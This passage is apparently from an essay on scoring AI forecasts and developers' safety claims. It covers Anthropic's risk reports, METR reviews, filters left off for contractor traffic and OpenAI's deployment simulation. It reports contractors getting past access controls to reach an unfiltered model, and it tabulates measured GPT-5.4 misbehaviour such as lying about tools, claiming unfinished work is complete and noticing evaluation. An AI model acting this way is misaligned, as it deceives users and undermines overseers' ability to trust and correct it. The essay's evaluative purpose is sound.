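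In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 105 predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers. About 24% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true", and half were "false". They rated one prediction the most accurate, that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong argued that this was far from certain in 1999, although it looks like an easy prediction.

Armstrong asked the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019. This mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. Many of his other predictions were that technologies would become common, and once that happens it rarely reverses. A reviewer who ignores the deadline can therefore give him a higher score by doing the review later.

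### A list of failures chosen by a critic

In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published a post arguing that people gave too much weight to the risk estimates of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the early arguments that AI could cause human extinction. According to Garfinkel, dramatic and confident beliefs about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and the older ones had turned out to be wrong. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

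Garfinkel described the examples in his post as "cherry-picked" and said the post covered negative aspects of the record. One critic replied that the neutral title still suggested a balanced assessment. The critic also objected that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he held the view on nanotechnology, and had since disowned his early work. Garfinkel answered that old predictions are easier to judge because their outcomes are clearer. That is true, but it also means a list of clear failures will overrepresent what its subject believed when young.

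Another AI researcher objected more generally that other people escape such lists mainly because they have never made big claims, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Suppose two researchers are each wrong in about 40% of their bold claims, but one has made 50 such claims and the other five. The first will have about 20 failures and the second about two. A critic looking for four striking failures could find them in the first researcher's record but not in the second's, although the two are equally reliable.

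The same researcher argued that Yudkowsky was mainly valuable for identifying which ideas to take seriously, so the exact probabilities mattered less. A third participant disagreed, because people use the probabilities to make decisions. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone has little reason to work on preventing extinction from pandemics, but would have a strong reason if they put the chance below 50%. Grading the extinction forecast couldn't settle this disagreement, because nobody would be alive to confirm the forecast if it came true.

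Garfinkel later explained how he had chosen the examples, and said that leaving this out of the post was a significant oversight. A few years earlier he had read many old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions, which left him with a worse impression of Yudkowsky's record than he had expected. He decided to publish something after Yudkowsky wrote a post suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die soon, and he used the examples that came to mind first.

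Garfinkel originally meant his examples to represent the main belief behind Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. Choosing examples this way doesn't depend on whether the beliefs came true, so it could have produced a fair list. But Garfinkel found the category too vague to defend, thought his examples were probably a biased sample, and didn't want to spend the time on a thorough count. He therefore dropped the claim that they were representative and added the warnings.

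Garfinkel's list supports the claim that Yudkowsky made several confident predictions that failed. Readers can't work out a failure rate from it, because they don't know how many predictions Garfinkel left out. They also can't tell whether a similar search would have found as many failed predictions by someone else. Garfinkel still thinks the record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He bases that judgement on his wider reading, which is harder for others to check than a list.

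### AI 2027 and the choice of weights

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group included many specific predictions so that it could check them later. In February 2026, it published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each quantitative prediction, the group estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50% means half as fast.

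Its headline figure was roughly 65%, with each category of prediction weighted equally. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, according to a footnote. The figures differ because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, the processing power available to AI companies.

As an invented example, suppose the seven compute predictions were running at 95% of the scenario's pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, at 57.5%. The mean over the 15 predictions is (7 × 95 + 8 × 57.5)/15 = 75%. The mean over the five categories is (95 + 4 × 57.5)/5 = 65%. Someone who scored only two of the seven compute predictions and all eight of the others would also get a mean of 65% over those ten predictions.

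Weighting claims is therefore a milder form of selecting them. The covariance formula for selective scoring still holds when any weight W replaces R, so the weighted average differs from the plain average by Cov(W,S)/E[W]. The two averages differ whenever the more heavily weighted claims did better or worse than the rest.

The AI Futures Project says it did not want compute to dominate the average, because compute is less central to tracking AI progress. It is mostly uncertain about how capable a given amount of compute will make AI, and it can track capabilities directly. The argument is reasonable, and the group chose the average that made its scenario look less accurate. But it gave the argument after the outcomes were known, and other weights are just as easy to defend. A sceptic might care most about how much AI speeds up AI research, since the scenario's later events depend on it. On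 that measure the group gave itself only 17%, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

The choice of average also affects the forecast. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 84% gives about May 2027 to mid-2028.

In one case the group had to decide which prediction to grade, because its published graph of the length of coding tasks that AI would be able to complete contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind it. A reader who saw only the graph in 2025 would naturally use the 66% figure.

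The group judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but admitted that one had already been true when the scenario was published. Another predicted that chatbots in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" on social media. The scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, but Grok's was only partly provoked. The group called the incident a potential counterexample and left open how much it should count.

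The next review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. By then the AI Futures Project had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left a prediction about a Chinese company's compute ungraded for lack of data. Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed of AI progress, but it would be a mistake in a track record, because expired predictions are the ones a reviewer can grade. One of the removed predictions was a clear miss. The scenario had a leading coding benchmark reaching 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The removed compute predictions had mostly been on pace, however, so the removals did not all favour the scenario.

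By November the scenario looked too slow on one measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario does not reach that level until five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

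### A public scorecard

Every edition of the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them all. The report has made 78 predictions since 2018. Nine are not yet due, and the other 69 were graded as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

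The authors grade the predictions themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Counting all 13 partial hits as full hits would raise the hit rate to 67%. The effect is larger for the ten predictions made in 2025, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Their hit rate could be anything from 20% to 70%, depending on how the partial hits are counted. The authors publish a reason for each verdict so that readers can regrade the doubtful cases.

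They also score predictions by their original deadlines. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss a year later and kept that verdict when chips became central to US export controls. Some of Kurzweil's defenders wanted looser deadlines. One thought it unfair to call his solar power prediction wrong just because it came true two or three years late.

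A complete record also shows how much a partial one could mislead. A July 2026 analysis, which counted partial hits as half, gave the authors 75% for predictions about the AI industry and 38% for those about investment or geopolitics, so a reader who saw only one of these groups would have a very different opinion of them. Two of the three safety predictions came true, but three is far too few to judge how well the authors foresee danger. The breakdown by topic adds up to 57 predictions rather than the 59 graded at the time, leaving out one hit and one miss. Readers can detect this minor omission only because they have the total.

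The authors still choose what to predict. They prefer unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". So their 48% can't be compared with a coin toss or with Kurzweil's 42%. The summary figures also don't account for probabilities, so they can't show whether the authors were overconfident.

A surprising result can also prompt a complete review. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who had predicted in a January post that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After deciding that this prediction had failed, the forecaster reviewed all ten qualitative predictions in the post. Scoring all ten avoids the bias of looking only at the surprising one, but the review took place five months before the end of the year, too early to confirm any prediction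 that AI would not do something.

### Surveys and tournaments that score every question

Forecasters can't pick easy questions if somebody else sets them. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began asking people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses. It published the median forecast and the outcome for every question.

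| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | 60% likely | Yes |
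| OpenAI raises its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | 40% likely | Void |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | 65% likely | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

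In the full table, these forecasters predicted benchmark scores fairly well, apart from underestimating hacking ability, and were less accurate about effects on the wider world. Someone could make their record look better by quoting only the results for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, or worse by quoting only those for revenue and public concern.

The four questions about OpenAI's risk levels are the closest to risk claims, but the organisers could not resolve the one on persuasion because OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025. The median forecasts on the other three have a mean Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The mean over all four would have been 0.233 if OpenAI had kept the category and left its level unchanged, and 0.283 if it had raised the level. OpenAI thus determined which forecasts about its own decisions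 could be scored. I can find no sign that it had the survey in mind, but a developer could use the same method to prevent an awkward risk claim from being scored.

Companies' decisions about what to test and publish affect the other outcomes too. Some respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench because they expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, since such scores might attract scrutiny. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that two rival models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, in which case the median forecast was too low.

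The choice of questions and the mix of respondents also limit what the results can show. The organisers wanted to track the view of the future behind *AI 2027*, so about half of the questions concern benchmarks related to AI research. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their accuracy is weak evidence of how well forecasters with other views would do.

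Tournaments provide many more questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which developers enter AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

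The result depends heavily on which bots are included. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question. Comparing the professionals with the ten best bots is a reasonable way to find out what AI can do, but luck helps a bot reach the top ten, so picking them after the season can overstate their skill. The comparison is fair only if the team is picked using different questions from those used to compare it with the professionals.

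The professionals also forecast only 99 of the 297 scored questions in the spring tournament, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). This does not bias the comparison if both sides answer the same 99 and Metaculus chooses them before the outcomes are known. All 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, were due to resolve between January and May. A forecaster can do well on these without being good at judging rare disasters or risks that take years to develop.

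When entrants choose how many questions to answer, a ranking can mislead even if the organisers score every answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives an example from the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, a contest mainly for humans. One bot came 37th out of 551 entrants. It also came 37th among the 51 who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, so all of the roughly 500 less active entrants finished below it. To compare two forecasters fairly, a reviewer can score them on the questions that both answered.

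## Which of their own safety claims do AI companies go back to?

Tournament organisers set the questions and score all of them. An AI developer usually writes its own safety claims and then decides which ones to revisit. Anthropic has published rules for doing this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, each report must look back at:

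- "noteworthy" cases in which the company's safeguards changed, or departed from what the previous report described, and what this meant for the overall risk;
- decisions to start using certain powerful models inside the company between reports, and whether those decisions still appear reasonable in light of noteworthy new information;
- changes to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and any goals the company missed.

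### What the rules leave to Anthropic

The policy does not define "noteworthy", so Anthropic decides which changes to its safeguards to report. It also decides which internal models to cover, because the rule applies only to models it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic underestimates a model's risk, that mistake may also keep its decision to use the model from being reviewed.

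The rule on internal models comes closest to scoring, since it calls for Anthropic to judge a past decision with hindsight. But a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. A company may have good reasons to accept a 5% chance of an incident, and one time in twenty the incident will happen.

Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to grade every earlier conclusion about risk. Anthropic assesses the main threats afresh in each report, so a reader can compare two reports to see whether a rating has changed. If the rating is the same, Anthropic doesn't have to say whether the old one was right.

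Grading would be fairly easy to add. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The next report could review what has happened to each. Anthropic would first have to decide what evidence would count against a claim that something is "unlikely". It would also have to allow for links between the claims. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, by the company's own account, many of the other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities did. Eight correct claims would therefore be much weaker evidence than eight correct independent claims.

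Anthropic does grade its roadmap. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two goals, launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention (Anthropic, 2026). Goals like these are easy to score because the company controls the outcome, but meeting them does not show that its models are as safe as it said.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own policy. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic would pass if it followed every step but reached the wrong conclusion.

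Anthropic did a similar check on itself in October 2024. It found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The tests in one field were also not designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. The revised policy then extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic gave sensible reasons for both changes, but the old work would have had fewer failures under the new rules.

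### Other developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 deal mainly with decisions about new models. Each company tests a model against danger thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Both frameworks provide for their own revision, but neither requires the company to report regularly and publicly on whether its earlier safety conclusions held. OpenAI has separately compared some forecasts of its models' behaviour with what happened after release.

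*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Cohere documented that they substantially repeat their safety evaluations for major releases, while Mistral, DeepSeek and AI21 did not. Repeating a test on a new model is useful, but it does not check what the company predicted about the old one. Abraham and Bucknall also found that xAI's document for Grok 4.1 explicitly fixed an error in the company's earlier reporting, which is the kind of correction a track record needs.

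Both detailed cases below come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes more about its own mistakes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A reader who counted admitted failures would therefore rate Anthropic below companies that had not looked for any.

### A safeguard that was missing for eleven months

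Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers.

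A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so none of this traffic reached the company's usual review systems.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and rated the risk as very low. In August it wrote that the February report had not treated the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk, and it raised the February rating to low. Its policy did not explicitly require this change.

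To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts. A Claude model read every user message from the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

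Reading a random sample was sensible, but 30 transcripts are not many. If ten of the 378 had been concerning, reading 30 at random would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. The red-teaming transcripts also deserved particular attention, because an attacker working as a red-teamer would have made requests much like everyone else's. Anthropic writes in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

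The case shows why a hit rate can miss a serious error. Nobody knows of any resulting harm, so a reviewer who looked only at outcomes would score "very low risk" as a hit. Anthropic marked the claim down because, in the February report, it had overlooked 50,000 people who could use its models without the filters. It also wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

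The Next Web does not report how Anthropic discovered the gap. In April 2026, an outside tip exposed a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which was accessible this way without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

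OpenAI's disclosure prompted another revision in the August report. It had led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests, and after that search the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but said it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

### A claim just below a threshold

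Outsiders scrutinized Anthropic's claims about how much AI speeds up its own work more closely. In February, the company rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D) as very low. METR explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had become too capable for most of the tests of whether they could work alone.

METR (2026) published a review of that claim in May and judged the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own later tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate R&D in an important field. A hit rate would count the February claim as correct, even though Anthropic's evidence for it was poor.

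METR also kept the original claim visible. Anthropic planned to revise its public report in response, so METR published one review of the report as it first received it and another that accounted for the planned changes. It advised readers to use the review of the original report.

By August the question was whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its policy called "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and if automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. The doubling compounds, so in the policy's example, if the effective scale of AI normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate means 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July. Anyone grading its claim should use the July wording, because the August report covers models up to 15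 July.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

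The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out its uncertainty, which makes a large difference to a score. Suppose "plausible" meant a 40% chance that the true factor was above two. If the factor was above two, the private statement would get a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better), while a flat denial, read as a probability of 0%, would get 1. If the factor was below two, the private statement would get 0.16 and the denial would get 0. A developer that tells some readers it is uncertain and gives others a firm answer can later point to whichever claim scored better.

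In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought that the August report had understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had based this on an 11-week investigation in which it studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included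 models from other companies.

These ranges are too wide to settle whether the true value in July, estimated at 1.97, was above two. METR's baseline also differs from the one the policy requires, which is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. METR used a single 19-month period that included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, and a slow baseline makes later progress look faster.

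METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the investigation's published findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

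Because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold without saying whether its August claim was wrong. There is still no official assessment of that claim.

The policy also makes outside review depend partly on Anthropic's own judgement of whether a model has crossed the automated R&D threshold, which is the judgement that most needs outside review. Anthropic must obtain a full external review if it judges that a model has crossed the threshold and its report on that model is heavily redacted. If it wrongly judges that the model is just below the threshold, the requirement does not apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over Anthropic's governance, may request a review anyway, but had not done so when the August report came out. METR could investigate because Anthropic agreed to give it access.

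### When nobody can tell which model a claim was about

To score a safety claim, a reviewer has to know which model it describes. Developers often change a model after release, along with the filters and standing instructions around it, without changing the name customers see. Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change that affects users a *silent update*. They scored the nine companies on 29 questions about versions, change logs, retirement of old models and links to safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

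| What the company does | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Gives versions of its models distinct names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Documents how customers can stay on a fixed version | 5 |
| Allows outsiders to run and publish benchmarks | 3 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match the model on sale to its evaluation | 0 |
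| Ties its usage policy to a particular version | 0 |

Most of the companies publish substantial safety results, but an outsider can't confirm that any of these results describe the model now on sale. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can choose dated versions, such as one from 7 August 2025, but the document does not specify which version produced the results. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

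Anthropic is the only company that names the version it tested, but Abraham and Bucknall give it just partial credit. For its Opus 4.7 model, some of the results on tests for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is cautious if the aim is to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. However, readers don't see the other scores, and the highest may not come from the version that customers use.

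A developer could exploit this uncertainty. After an incident, it could say that the model involved was no longer the one it had called safe. If nothing went wrong, it could take credit for its original judgement even if a later filter had prevented the harm. Suppose that 40 of the 200 claims in the running example concern models that the developer has since changed without a record. Even with the other 160 graded correctly, the highest and lowest possible hit rates would be 20 percentage points apart.

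The missing biological filters show that protection depends on the setting as well as the model. Contractors could use the same Claude model as ordinary customers but without the filters, so a test with the filters on would have been accurate only for the customers.

Abraham and Bucknall studied only what outsiders can see, and one person assigned the scores, though a co-author checked the evidence for them. A low score does not show that a company sold something different from what it tested. Abraham and Bucknall do show that a better link between the tested model and the sold one is possible. Replicate, a service that hosts other companies' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the code can later confirm that a model is identical to the one tested.

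### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all have rules about developers' safety statements, but none requires a company to score its past claims one by one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives a company a reason not to repeat an old claim it knows is false, but doesn't require it to look for other false claims. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they keep the unredacted text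 for five years, which would allow a later audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows a similar approach, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring companies to recheck their safety claims. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. An update can also replace an old conclusion without assessing whether it was correct. Abraham and Bucknall write that such rules often depend on whether a change is "material", without clearly defining the word.

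Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework published in December 2025 that covers hacking and harmful manipulation as well as biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic's Risk Reports do not treat hacking as a main threat, which thezvi finds odd. A failed claim about hacking ability might therefore fall outside the look-back rules in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

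### Why companies withhold evidence

Under its policy, Anthropic's reasons for redacting a Risk Report include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees must see the full text. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see it, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

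A company can withhold much of the evidence in an assessment for these reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training. It could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but not what Anthropic had removed. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

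The reason for withholding details is plausible, since a detailed account of what made research faster could help competitors do the same. But it applies most strongly when research has sped up more than the company claimed, because the evidence would then be most useful to a rival. Readers will therefore tend to see less of the evidence for the most important errors.

Terms vary between reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the four participating companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether evidence they can't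 see would have changed the result.

Anthropic also asked a Claude model to check the August report against internal messages, documents and code. Claude noted its conflict of interest and called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but objected that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also found that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and argued that the company could have published an abstract version.

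Anthropic printed these criticisms, called them fair, and said some would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. Time pressure was also a reason it changed its policy in 2024, when it found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. A company that also has to review old claims will need to take staff from testing new models or hire more.

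## What happened when a developer predicted a model's behaviour and checked after release?

OpenAI researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4, a model that runs in ChatGPT, would misbehave in 20 listed ways, then measured how often it did so with real users and published the result for all 20. None of these policies or laws requires this, and OpenAI has done it once. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call the method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

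### Replaying old conversations

Developers usually test a model with prompts that they wrote or picked because they are likely to cause trouble. Such tests can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use. Deployment simulation estimates the frequency in five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
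2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a way of measuring each listed behaviour, in this case a set of instructions for an AI grader. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

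The method also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: some 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 behaviours were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a web search. The team preregistered three hypotheses:

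- The forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than estimates based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 replies or more.

### How the forecasts did

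The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
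| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
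| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mentioning that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The closest forecast was for help with violent wrongdoing, where the forecast and actual rates were both 15.9. Compared with using GPT-5.2's old rate as the prediction, the simulation improved most for lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this rate would fall well below GPT-5.2's, to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast.

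To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulated and real environments. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. The team estimates that the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect environment. They suspect the software they used to generate the replies, which they have since changed.

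For the first two hypotheses, the registered score for each behaviour was

−θ log p − (1 − θ) log(1 − p)

where p is the forecast rate and θ the actual one. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better. The simulation beat GPT-5.2's old rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours but did slightly worse on average, so the first hypothesis found no support (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

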